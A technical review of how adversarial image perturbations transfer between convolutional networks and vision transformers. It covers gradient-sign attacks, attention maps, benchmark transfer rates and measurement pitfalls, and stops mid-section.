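# Transfer of adversarial images between convolutional networks and vision transformers, and the effect of attention-guided losses

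## Adversarial examples, the two kinds of network, and attention maps

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The perturbation is the difference between the adversarial example and the clean image, and people usually cannot see it. An adversarial example made to mislead one classifier often transfers, meaning that it also misleads another classifier that the attacker did not use to make it. Transfer is less common when one classifier is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which builds its features from small local filters, and the other is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and relates them through an operation called self-attention. Attackers sometimes try to improve transfer with an attention map, a heat map of the image regions that a model's decision appears to depend on.

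### The attacker's problem

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for a clean image and $y$ for its correct label, so that $f(x)=y$. An untargeted attack searches for an image $x'$ with

$$f(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the budget. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets every red, green and blue value change by up to eight levels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the CNN GoogLeNet gave to a photograph with a much smaller perturbation, no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

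Studies of transfer tend to allow larger pixel changes. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, used a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255) on the tiny images of the CIFAR datasets and 0.062 (about 16/255) on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) also treat 16/255 as common practice in their review, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*.

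In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label $y^*$ and needs $f(x')=y^*$. This is harder than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. Wang and colleagues run targeted attacks for 300 rounds of computation and untargeted ones for 10.

A white-box attacker has a network's architecture and trained weights, and can use them to compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker, who lacks this access, can send the network many queries and work from its answers, or use a transfer attack, which needs no queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an adversarial example on an available network, the surrogate, and then gives it to a different network, the target model. The transfer rate is the share of such examples that the target model misclassifies. Cross-architecture transfer is transfer from a CNN to a ViT or the reverse. Mahmood and colleagues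 found it to be "unexpectedly low".

### The gradient-sign attacks

Training a classifier means lowering a loss $J(x,y)$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Backpropagation supplies the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and training moves the weights against it. An attack leaves the weights alone, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, written $\nabla_x J(x,y)$, and moves the pixels along it so that the loss rises. The one-step version from Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, is

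$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

The sign function turns each positive entry of the gradient into $+1$ and each negative one into $-1$, so every colour value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more.

The same linear reasoning explains why such faint changes work. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. Changing each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with $m=0.01$ and $\epsilon=8/255$ the shift is about 47, although each value contributes only about 0.0003. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out because its expected effect on the sum is zero.

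Real networks are only roughly linear, and the approximation gets worse with distance from the clean image. The iterative attack, I-FGSM, therefore takes $T$ small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_0=x,\qquad x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $t$ is the step number, and the clipping function moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. A common choice is $\alpha=\epsilon/T$, for instance ten steps of 1.6/255 for a budget of 16/255. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) notes that the procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD) when it starts from a random point inside the budget.

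Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argued that one step underfits the surrogate, while many greedy steps overfit it: the perturbation settles into a local maximum of the loss that belongs to that one network. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\,g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1}),\qquad g_0=0 .$$

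The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step, and $\mu=0$ gives the plain iterative attack. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts all steps on the same scale, because raw gradients vary a good deal in size between steps. If a pixel value's scaled gradients over three steps are $+0.3$, $-0.1$ and $+0.2$, the plain iterative attack moves it up, down and up again. With $\mu=1$, the running total is 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.4, so the value moves up every time.

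In their tests with the CNN Inception v3 as the surrogate, taking many steps instead of one raised the attack's success on Inception v3 from 72.3% to 100% but lowered it on a related network, Inception v4, from 28.2% to 22.8%. Adding momentum raised success on Inception v4 to 48.8% and kept it at 100% on Inception v3. For a targeted attack, the loss uses $y^*$ in place of $y$, and the update subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss for the chosen wrong label falls. Wang and colleagues use the momentum attack as the default base for most of the other methods in their benchmark, which means that many newer attacks are this loop with a different loss or a modified gradient.

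### One image, two networks

A convolution slides a small filter, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, using the same weights throughout. The resulting grid is called a feature map. Each layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps, which the next layer filters in turn. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. This field is 3 pixels wide after one 3-by-3 layer, 5 after two, and $2L+1$ after $L$ layers. A unit would then need 112 layers to span a 224-pixel image, so CNNs shrink the grid at several points to make the receptive field grow faster. Layers near the input can respond only to local features such as edges and texture, and the network combines information from distant parts of the image only in later layers.

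The vision transformer does without most of this. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) divides a 224-by-224 image into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns the 768 colour values of each patch into a vector, called a token. The network adds a learned position code to each token, because the token otherwise has no record of where its patch was. It also adds a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image, at the front of the sequence. After the last layer the classifier uses only the class token, so information from the patches can affect the label only by reaching that token through self-attention.

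Self-attention works as follows. From each token the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. With these stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ for the length of a key,

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad \text{output} = AV .$$

Entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$'s value vector in token $i$'s output. The softmax makes the entries in each row positive and sum to one, so each token's output is a weighted average of all the value vectors, including those from distant parts of the image. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. A skip connection then adds the layer's input to its output, and a small fully connected network processes each token separately.

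The first layer of a ViT can therefore relate opposite corners of an image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues checked whether trained models do this by measuring the average distance over which each head gathers information, a counterpart to the receptive field. In the lowest layers, some heads already covered most of the image while others stayed close to their own patch, and the distance grew with depth for all heads. They also note that a CNN builds locality and two-dimensional neighbourhoods into every layer, whereas a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data.

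Studies of transfer often use the same few models. Among the CNNs, VGG is a plain stack of layers with small filters. ResNet adds skip connections around groups of layers, and the number in a name such as ResNet-50 is the number of layers. In DenseNet, each layer receives the feature maps of all earlier layers in its block. ViT-B/16, the "Base" transformer, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and uses patches of 16×16 pixels. ViT-L has 24 layers.

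DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B but uses a training recipe that works with less data. One version of DeiT also has a distillation token, through which it learns from the predictions of a second network, the teacher. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) reports that this version learns more from a CNN teacher than from an equally good transformer. A distilled DeiT therefore has some CNN influence in its training, which may matter when it serves as the "ViT" in a transfer experiment.

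*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces a transformer that resembles a convolutional network in some ways. The network starts from patches of only 4 by 4 pixels and restricts self-attention to windows of 7 by 7 patches. Every other layer shifts the windows by half their width, so that information can cross their borders. Between stages the network merges each 2-by-2 block of patches, so the grid shrinks from 56 by 56 to 7 by 7, as in a ResNet. Swin has no class token; it averages the final grid before classifying.

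### Three kinds of attention map

Grad-CAM came first, and its authors designed it for CNNs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of a late convolutional layer and ask how strongly each one supports a chosen class $c$. If $s^c$ is the network's score for that class before the softmax, and $Z$ is the number of positions in a map, then

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c = \operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

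The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average effect on the score of a small increase in map $k$. The heat map $L^c$ is the weighted sum of the maps, with the ReLU setting negative totals to zero. If two feature maps have weights 0.5 and $-0.2$, a position where their values are 4 and 1 has a total of 1.8. A position where their values are 1 and 6 has a total of $-0.7$, which the ReLU sets to zero. For VGG, the result is a 14-by-14 grid, which is then enlarged to the size of the image.

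Grad-CAM can be applied to transformers by putting a layer's patch tokens back on their grid and treating them as feature maps. In a ViT, the layer must come before the last self-attention step, because after that step the patch tokens no longer influence the class token and their gradients are zero. In the attack literature, "attention map" often means a Grad-CAM map rather than a map of self-attention weights. For example, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses Grad-CAM on both CNNs and ViTs, and bases its attack on the observation that the two families' maps often differ.

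Class-token attention reads the weights straight from the model. In the last layer, the class token's row of $A$ contains one weight for each patch; averaged over the $H$ heads, the map is

$$a_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(h)}_{\mathrm{cls},\,j}.$$

In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) found that the attention maps of individual heads trace the outlines of objects in a ViT trained without labels. ViTs trained with labels showed this less clearly. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) also reports that the maps in this kind of model often pick out the main object, but describes them as noisy.

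A deeper difficulty is that by the last layer a token no longer stands for its own patch. Eleven rounds of averaging have mixed others into it. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Because of the skip connection, a layer's output is roughly $V + \bar{A}V = (\bar{A}+I)V$, where $\bar{A}$ is the attention matrix averaged over heads and $I$ is the identity matrix. Halving makes the rows sum to one again, and the layers multiply together:

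$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac12 \bar{A}_\ell + \tfrac12 I,\qquad R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1 .$$

The class token's row of $R$ is the attention map. Some papers, such as *GMAR* (2025), omit the factors of $1/2$, which multiplies $R$ by $2^L$ but doesn't change the map after rescaling.

A model with two layers and three tokens is small enough to do by hand. Let the tokens be the class token, patch $p$ and patch $q$, in that order, with attention matrices

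$$\bar{A}_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.6&0.2\\0.2&0.4&0.4\\0&0.8&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar{A}_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2&0.6\\0.4&0.4&0.2\\0.2&0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Averaging each with the identity gives

$$\hat{A}_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3&0.1\\0.1&0.7&0.2\\0&0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat{A}_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.1&0.3\\0.2&0.7&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The class token's row of $R=\hat{A}_2\hat{A}_1$ is the top row of $\hat{A}_2$ times $\hat{A}_1$. Its entry for $p$ is

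$$0.6\times0.3+0.1\times0.7+0.3\times0.4=0.37,$$

and its entry for $q$ is

$$0.6\times0.1+0.1\times0.2+0.3\times0.6=0.26 .$$

The remaining 0.37 stays with the class token. Class-token attention in the last layer gives $q$ three times the weight of $p$ (0.6 against 0.2), yet rollout ranks $p$ higher. This is largely due to the last term in the sum for $p$. In layer 1 the token at $q$ attended to $p$ with a weight of 0.8, so by layer 2 part of the information at $q$ came from $p$. Two reasonable maps of the same model on the same image can therefore rank the patches differently.

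Rollout assumes that attention combines linearly from layer to layer, as *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out, and it ignores the value vectors and the fully connected networks. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout also gives one map per image regardless of class, whereas Grad-CAM gives separate maps for "cat" and "dog". That study does not apply rollout to Swin, which in any case has no class token row to read.

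### Attention maps and the loss gradient

A gradient-sign attack uses only the sign of each entry in the loss gradient, which has 150,528 entries for a 224-by-224 image. None of these maps provides those signs. A Grad-CAM map on VGG has 196 entries, none of them negative, so an attacker cannot use it to decide whether to brighten or darken a pixel. Class-token attention and rollout involve no derivatives. They measure how much of one token the model mixes into another, which may be a lot even where a small change to the patch would not affect the output.

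Grad-CAM does use a gradient, but of a different function with respect to different variables. It differentiates one class's score with respect to feature maps. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_c \big(p_c - \mathbf{1}[c=y]\big)\,\nabla_x s^c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$ and the bracket term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Every class enters. An attack can succeed by raising a rival's score while the evidence for the correct class stays where it was.

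Selvaraju and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still highlighted the cat and the dog. The researchers reasonably took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise, but it also means that a perturbation can change the predicted label without moving the maps for the original classes.

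Abnar and Zuidema measured how closely attention weights track input gradients in language models. In a six-layer transformer that they trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, the rank correlation between top-layer rollout and input gradients averaged 0.54, compared with 0.46 for raw attention. In DistilBERT, a larger model tuned to judge the sentiment of sentences, the rollout correlation was 0.13.

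## How much transfers, in which direction, and how it is measured

Suppose the target model already mislabels a photograph before anyone has altered it. If it mislabels the adversarial version too, the attack has achieved nothing, yet a careless count would record a success. Mahmood and colleagues avoid this by using only images that both networks classify correctly. For a surrogate $C_i$, a target model $C_j$ and an attack $A_{C_i}$ that uses only the surrogate, they define the transfer rate over $m$ such images as

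$$t_{i,j}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\,C_j\big(A_{C_i}(x_k,y_k)\big)\neq y_k\,\big].$$

The bracket is 1 when the target model misclassifies the adversarial example and 0 otherwise. Swapping $i$ and $j$ means generating new perturbations from the other network, so $t_{i,j}$ and $t_{j,i}$ can differ. Between CNNs and ViTs they often differ by a factor of two or more.

### The 2021 transfer matrix

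Mahmood and colleagues made the first large comparison of the two families, using seven models on ImageNet: ViT-B/16, two versions of ViT-L/16 (for 224-pixel and 512-pixel images), ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and two Big Transfer models (BiTs), which are CNNs pretrained on a larger image collection before training on ImageNet. For every pair of models, they ran FGSM, PGD and the momentum attack on 1,000 images with a budget of 0.062 and kept the highest of the three transfer rates. With access to a model's own gradients, PGD and the momentum attack each reduced all seven models to 0.0% accuracy, so weak attacks do not explain the low transfer rates below.

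Part of the result follows, in percent. Rows are surrogates and columns are target models.

| Surrogate | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | BiT-50x1 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 40.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9 | – | 40.0 | 43.7 | 40.8 |
| BiT-50x1 | 9.8 | 8.4 | – | 24.7 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 55.3 | – | 86.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 54.1 | 89.4 | – |

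(The paper's text and its table caption disagree about which axis holds the surrogate. The worked figures in the text fit the caption, which puts surrogates in the rows.)

Adversarial examples from ViT-B/16 fool ResNet-50 44.0% of the time, while those from ResNet-50 fool ViT-B/16 only 23.8% of the time. For every mixed pair in the table, the rate is higher from the ViT to the CNN (40.0% to 44.0%) than from the CNN to the ViT (8.4% to 25.9%). Examples from ResNet-50 fool ResNet-152, another CNN, 86.7% of the time.

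Architecture family only roughly predicts transfer, though. BiT-50x1 is a CNN, but only 24.7% of its examples fool ResNet-50, about the same share as ResNet-50 achieves against ViT-B/16. The two BiTs transfer poorly even to each other (24.9% and 28.0%). Image size also matters. Examples from the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 fool ViT-B/16 28.0% of the time and ResNet-50 28.4% of the time, so the shared architecture gives no advantage here. Mahmood and colleagues treat ViTs, BiTs and ResNets as three separate groups, and later use the low transfer between groups in a defence that combines a ViT with a BiT.

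The direction of the asymmetry also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images made on ViT-B/16 fool ResNet-56, a small CNN, 13.9% of the time, while images made on ResNet-56 fool ViT-B/16 9.0% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the rates are 9.0% from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-56 and 22.2% from ResNet-56 to ViT-B/16, so the CNN is the better surrogate. The same reversal occurs for every pairing of a ViT with a ResNet on CIFAR-100. For pairings of a ViT with a BiT, the direction of the asymmetry on both CIFAR datasets is the same as on ImageNet.

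### What attacks reached by 2026

The matrix predates most of the attacks in use today. Wang, Ge and colleagues compared dozens of them in their February 2026 benchmark, with 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps of 1.6/255. The surrogate is usually ResNet-50. Some of their untargeted success rates, in percent:

| Attack from ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
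|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| GRA | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 70.9 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

GRA averages gradients from several points around the current image, MEF searches for regions where the loss is high and flat, and OPS computes gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed copies. The momentum attack fools VGG-16 four times as often as it fools ViT. For GRA the ratio is below two, and for OPS the two success rates differ by 8.2 percentage points. In every row, adversarial images made on a CNN fool Swin, the transformer with windows and a shrinking grid, more often than they fool the plain ViT.

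An attack that does well on CNNs may do badly on a ViT, so a study that tests only on CNNs can pick the wrong attack for a ViT. In the benchmark, LinBP, which backpropagates through a CNN as if some of its ReLUs were absent, reaches 87.7% on VGG-16 but 18.9% on ViT. VMI-FGSM, a variant of the momentum attack that corrects each gradient with gradients from nearby images, does worse on VGG-16 (70.8%) but better on ViT (31.9%). *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar reversal between LinBP and SGM, which gives more weight to gradients that pass through skip connections. With ResNet-50 as the source model, LinBP did better than SGM on VGG-16 (91.5% versus 85.4%) but worse on ViT-B/16 (9.5% versus 13.4%).

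Attacking several CNNs at once can help less than using a stronger attack on one CNN. When Wang, Ge and colleagues made each perturbation on four CNNs together, the basic version of the attack fooled ViT 32.2% of the time. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the momentum attack fooled ViT 14.5% of the time and GRA 46.3%.

The benchmark has no plain momentum attack from a ViT, so the 14.5% has no exact counterpart in the reverse direction. It includes ten attacks designed for a ViT surrogate, whose success rates on ResNet-50 range from 24.6% to 76.8%, with a median of about 50%. The 17 comparable attacks that modify a ResNet-50 surrogate or its training have success rates on ViT from 14.2% to 75.3%, with a median of 26.1%. ViTs therefore still look like the better surrogates, although the two groups of attacks differ in other ways besides direction.

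Part of the difference may come from how easy each target is to fool. All ten ViT-based attacks fooled VGG-16, an old CNN, more often than they fooled PiT, which is itself a transformer. TGR, for example, fooled VGG-16 80.3% of the time and PiT 61.3% of the time.

Yu and colleagues ran a momentum attack in both directions. It succeeded 21.6% of the time from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 and 6.2% in reverse. They also tested attacks on the averaged outputs of 18 models of several kinds. Against this combination, the momentum attack succeeded 17.8% of the time from ViT-B/16, 14.9% from DeiT-B/16 and 8.6% from ResNet-50, but only 4.0% from a Swin transformer. Attacks therefore seem to transfer better from ViT and its close relative DeiT than from ResNet-50, but not from Swin.

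Targeted attacks transfer much less often. Yu and colleagues measured rates near zero for most models and methods. The highest rates in the benchmark came from L2T, which learns which image transformations to apply at each step. It produced the chosen wrong label 80.5% of the time on VGG-16 and 41.5% of the time on ViT. Logit, a simpler attack that directly raises the score of the chosen class, succeeded 22.8% and 2.4% of the time on the same two models.

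### Clean errors and the choice of images

The benchmark's formula for success divides the number of wrong answers by the number of adversarial examples, with no condition that the target model was right about the clean images. Let $c$ be the share of clean images that the target model mislabels, and suppose it goes on mislabelling them after the attack. If $t$ is the transfer rate on the remaining images, the reported success rate is

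$$s = c+(1-c)\,t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{s-c}{1-c}.$$

With $c=0.2$, an attack that does nothing at all scores 20%.

I-FGSM fools ViT on 7.5% of the benchmark's images, so ViT's error rate without any attack is unlikely to be higher than that. Setting $c=0.075$ reduces the momentum attack's success rate from 14.5% to about 7.6%, so the true rate on correctly classified images should lie between these two figures. The same correction lowers the rate for OPS only from 90.6% to 89.8%. Clean errors therefore distort the results of weak attacks the most, which inflates the scores of the older baselines that a new method has to beat.

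An extreme case appears in medical imaging. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, ran ImageNet-trained classifiers on skin, tissue, retina and chest images without any further training, and counted wrong answers over whole test sets. Their budgets ranged from 2/255 to 32/255. Across this 16-fold increase, the success rate of attacks from one CNN to another stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%. Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success is largely independent of the size of the perturbation. A simpler explanation is that models with no training on these diagnoses were mostly wrong from the start, which would leave the budget little to change. (All their transfer tests stayed within one family, so they have no bearing on the gap between CNNs and ViTs.)

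Filtering out clean errors also selects for easy images when many models must classify each image correctly. Yu and colleagues used 5,000 validation images that all seven of their surrogates classified correctly. ViT-L/16 was not one of the surrogates, but it misclassified only 1.0% of these images after a PGD attack from ResNet-50, and its clean error on them can hardly be higher than that. The ViT-L/16 that Mahmood and colleagues tested misclassified 18.0% of ordinary ImageNet images. An image that all eight networks classify correctly is probably further from their decision boundaries, so a strict filter is likely to lower the transfer rate by more than the clean errors it removes.

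Yu and colleagues also require that an example fooled the surrogate before they count it. This changes little for most attacks, which fool the surrogate nearly every time. It matters more for an attack like IR, which fooled ResNet-50 on 92.8% of images, because the calculation excludes its failures on the surrogate.

### Large budgets and stricter tests

With a perturbation budget of 16/255, an attacker can speckle or blur an image enough to confuse networks that share no particular weakness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that untargeted tests at this budget therefore overstate transfer. They ran seven attacks from ResNet-50 on 500 images that every model tested classified correctly. They then repeated the tests with a budget of 4/255, which they recommend as the main test, and with targeted attacks, because general damage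 to an image rarely produces the label the attacker wants.

The results for ViT-B are below, in percent, next to those Wang, Ge and colleagues report for the same attacks at 16/255. BFA and P2FA disturb the surrogate's internal features, and AWT adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack.

| Attack from ResNet-50 | February benchmark, 16/255 | July study, 16/255 | July study, 4/255 | July study, targeted, 16/255 |
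|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | – | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| P2FA | 43.7 | 16.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| BFA | 52.7 | 30.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| MEF | 68.4 | 33.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| AWT | 60.0 | 39.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| OPS | 90.6 | 65.0 | 8.2 | 10.6 |

At 4/255, only OPS transfers clearly better than the other attacks. The others differ by only a handful of images, since 1.4% of 500 is seven images and 3.0% is fifteen. All of them still fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, at least 94% of the time.

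These numbers show how much the headline rates depend on the budget. They are weaker evidence that general damage is the cause, because a smaller budget reduces the success of any transfer attack, whether or not the two models share a weakness. Perturbation size alone can't explain the results at 16/255, because PGD had the same budget and fooled ViT-B on only 3.0% of the images. The effect of MEF and OPS therefore comes from the pattern of their perturbations, which might degrade images for any network or exploit something that ResNet-50 and ViT-B have in common. Random noise with the same strength and smoothness would be a useful control.

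Wang, Zheng and colleagues also point to the choice of surrogate. Plain PGD at 16/255, run on a Swin-B trained with adversarial examples, fooled ViT-B on 71.4% of the images and ResNet-50 on 79.0%. They take this to mean that the common test is too permissive, but it could just as well mean that such a surrogate yields better perturbations.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues' more convincing tests compare one architecture trained in two ways. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% in the reverse direction. Because adversarial training makes a target more resistant to every attack, they also divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target. White-box PGD fools the adversarially trained ResNet-50 32.2% of the time, so the adjusted rate for transfer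 to it is still only about 1%. A difference in training can therefore block transfer within one architecture as much as switching from a CNN to a ViT.

They also tested ConvNeXt-B, a recent CNN. PGD attacks from ResNet-50 at 16/255 fooled it on 8.8% of the images, barely more than the 6.8% for the transformer Swin-B. With MEF the gap was much larger, at 70.6% against 43.8%. Many of the large gaps reported in the literature come from tests that use VGG-16 or MobileNet-v2 as the CNN target, and these older networks are easy to fool.

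Yu and colleagues made the test stricter by requiring an adversarial example to work on many targets. They tested examples on the averaged output of 18 models, and also counted how many of the 18 each example fooled and what share of examples fooled all of them. Examples made with the momentum attack on ResNet-50 fooled 6.5 of the 18 models on average, but only 0.38% fooled all 18. The highest share that fooled all 18 was 5.56%, from an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate.

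Not every attack strictly enforces the perturbation budget. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) report in *Latent Transfer Attack* that their method fools ViT-B/16 on 71.3% of adversarial images made using ResNet-50, 21.8 percentage points above the best alternative they tried. The method adjusts a compressed code from which a second network rebuilds the image. It penalizes changes to pixel values larger than 16/255 but does not clip them, so some may exceed the budget imposed on the competing attacks.

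Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that some researchers test target models on adversarial examples with fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files cannot store. They recommend saving every example as a PNG or JPG before the test.

### One attack, one pair, four results

It is therefore hard to say how often the attack works in the simplest case, which is the momentum attack from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 with a budget of about 16/255. *Season* (Wang, Gao and Xu, 2026) reports a rate of 29.3%, about twice the 14.5% in the February benchmark.

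| Study | Images | Condition for an image to count | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 5,000 from ImageNet validation | all seven surrogates correct; example fools ResNet-50 | 6.2 |
| Wang, Ge and colleagues | 1,000 ImageNet-style | none in the formula | 14.5 |
| Mahmood and colleagues | 1,000 from ImageNet | both models correct; best of three attacks | 23.8 |
| Wang, Gao and Xu | 5,000 from ImageNet validation | ResNet-50 correct | 29.3 |

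The difference between 14.5% and 29.3% is too large to be due to chance. The lower figure has a margin of error of about two points either way, based on 1,000 images, and the higher figure is based on 5,000 images.

Wang, Gao and Xu used larger steps than the benchmark, but this probably did not raise their success rate. Their ten steps of 2/255 add up to more than the budget, so a pixel value can reach the limit even if one step goes the wrong way. With the benchmark's steps of 1.6/255, a value reaches the limit only if all ten steps go the same way. However, when they ran the momentum attack with steps of 1.6/255 on a subset of 1,024 images, its average success rate over their eight target models was 65.8%, slightly above the 63.7% in the main experiment. If the subset was unusually easy to attack, that could have hidden a benefit from larger steps.

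Clean errors probably account for some of the gap. Wang, Gao and Xu required only ResNet-50 to classify the clean images correctly, so ViT-B/16 may have misclassified some of them even before the attack. If it misclassified 10% of them, the formula above would reduce the 29.3% to 21.4%. For the result to fall to 14.5%, ViT-B/16 would have to misclassify about 17%. That seems too many for images that ResNet-50 gets right, since the ViT-B/16 that Mahmood and colleagues tested misclassified 19.7% of ImageNet images overall.

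The images and the weights could still explain the difference. The *Season* rates are also higher for other targets, at 76.7% against 53.4% for MobileNet-v2 and 45.7% against 28.1% for Swin. A difference that appears on both CNNs and transformers suggests a common cause, such as the surrogate or the photographs, more than one specific to ViT-B/16. The name "ResNet-50" does not identify a single set of weights. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that torchvision now distributes ResNets that were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust than the older versions. They advise everyone to use the new weights so that results are comparable. The benchmark also lists its transformer only as "ViT", without giving its size, which affects the results. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the momentum attack from ResNet-50 fooled the small, base and large ViTs 10.1%, 6.2% and 2.8% of the time.

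The contrast with the July study by Wang, Zheng and colleagues is harder to explain by clean errors. They report 65.0% for OPS where the benchmark has 90.6%, although both used the same public collection of ImageNet-style images and the same attack library. Correcting the benchmark for clean errors lowers its figure by less than a point, so the remaining difference must come from something else, perhaps the model weights or the easier images that passed the July study's filter. The two targeted results for OPS are much closer, at 10.6% and 13.0%. Clean errors barely inflate targeted rates, because they almost never match the attacker's chosen label. But with only one attack to compare, the agreement may be a coincidence.

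Studies with similar protocols get similar transfer rates. Shaar and colleagues drew their own 1,000 ImageNet images and ran seven attacks that are also in the February benchmark, transferring adversarial images from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 with a perturbation limit of 16/255. All seven rates were within 4.3 percentage points of the benchmark's. P2FA, for example, scored 39.4% in their study and 43.7% in the benchmark, while MFAA scored 24.0% and 24.4%.

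The next comparison changed only the surrogate. P2FA images made on ResNet-152 fooled ViT-B/16 57.7% of the time, and those made on VGG-16 fooled it 15.2% of the time. For BFA the rates were 66.6% and 30.4%. With both attacks, the two ordinary CNNs differed by more than 35 percentage points, which a single figure for transfer "from CNNs to ViTs" would not show.

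## Why some perturbations carry over

Even two ordinary CNNs, such as ResNet-152 and VGG-16, can differ widely in how well their adversarial images transfer to the same ViT. To a first approximation, the difference depends on how closely each CNN's loss gradients match the ViT's.

### Gradient alignment

Let $g$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the pixels of a clean image, and let $h$ be the gradient of the target model's loss. A gradient-sign attack changes pixel value $i$ by $\delta_i=\epsilon\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$ and makes no use of $h$. If the target's loss $J_t$ is roughly linear over such small changes, then

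$$J_t(x+\delta)-J_t(x)\;\approx\;\sum_i \delta_i h_i\;=\;\epsilon\sum_i h_i\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\;\le\;\epsilon\sum_i |h_i| .$$

A white-box attacker reaches the limit on the right, because the signs then match everywhere. Demontis, Melis and colleagues derived this result for several kinds of budget in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018).

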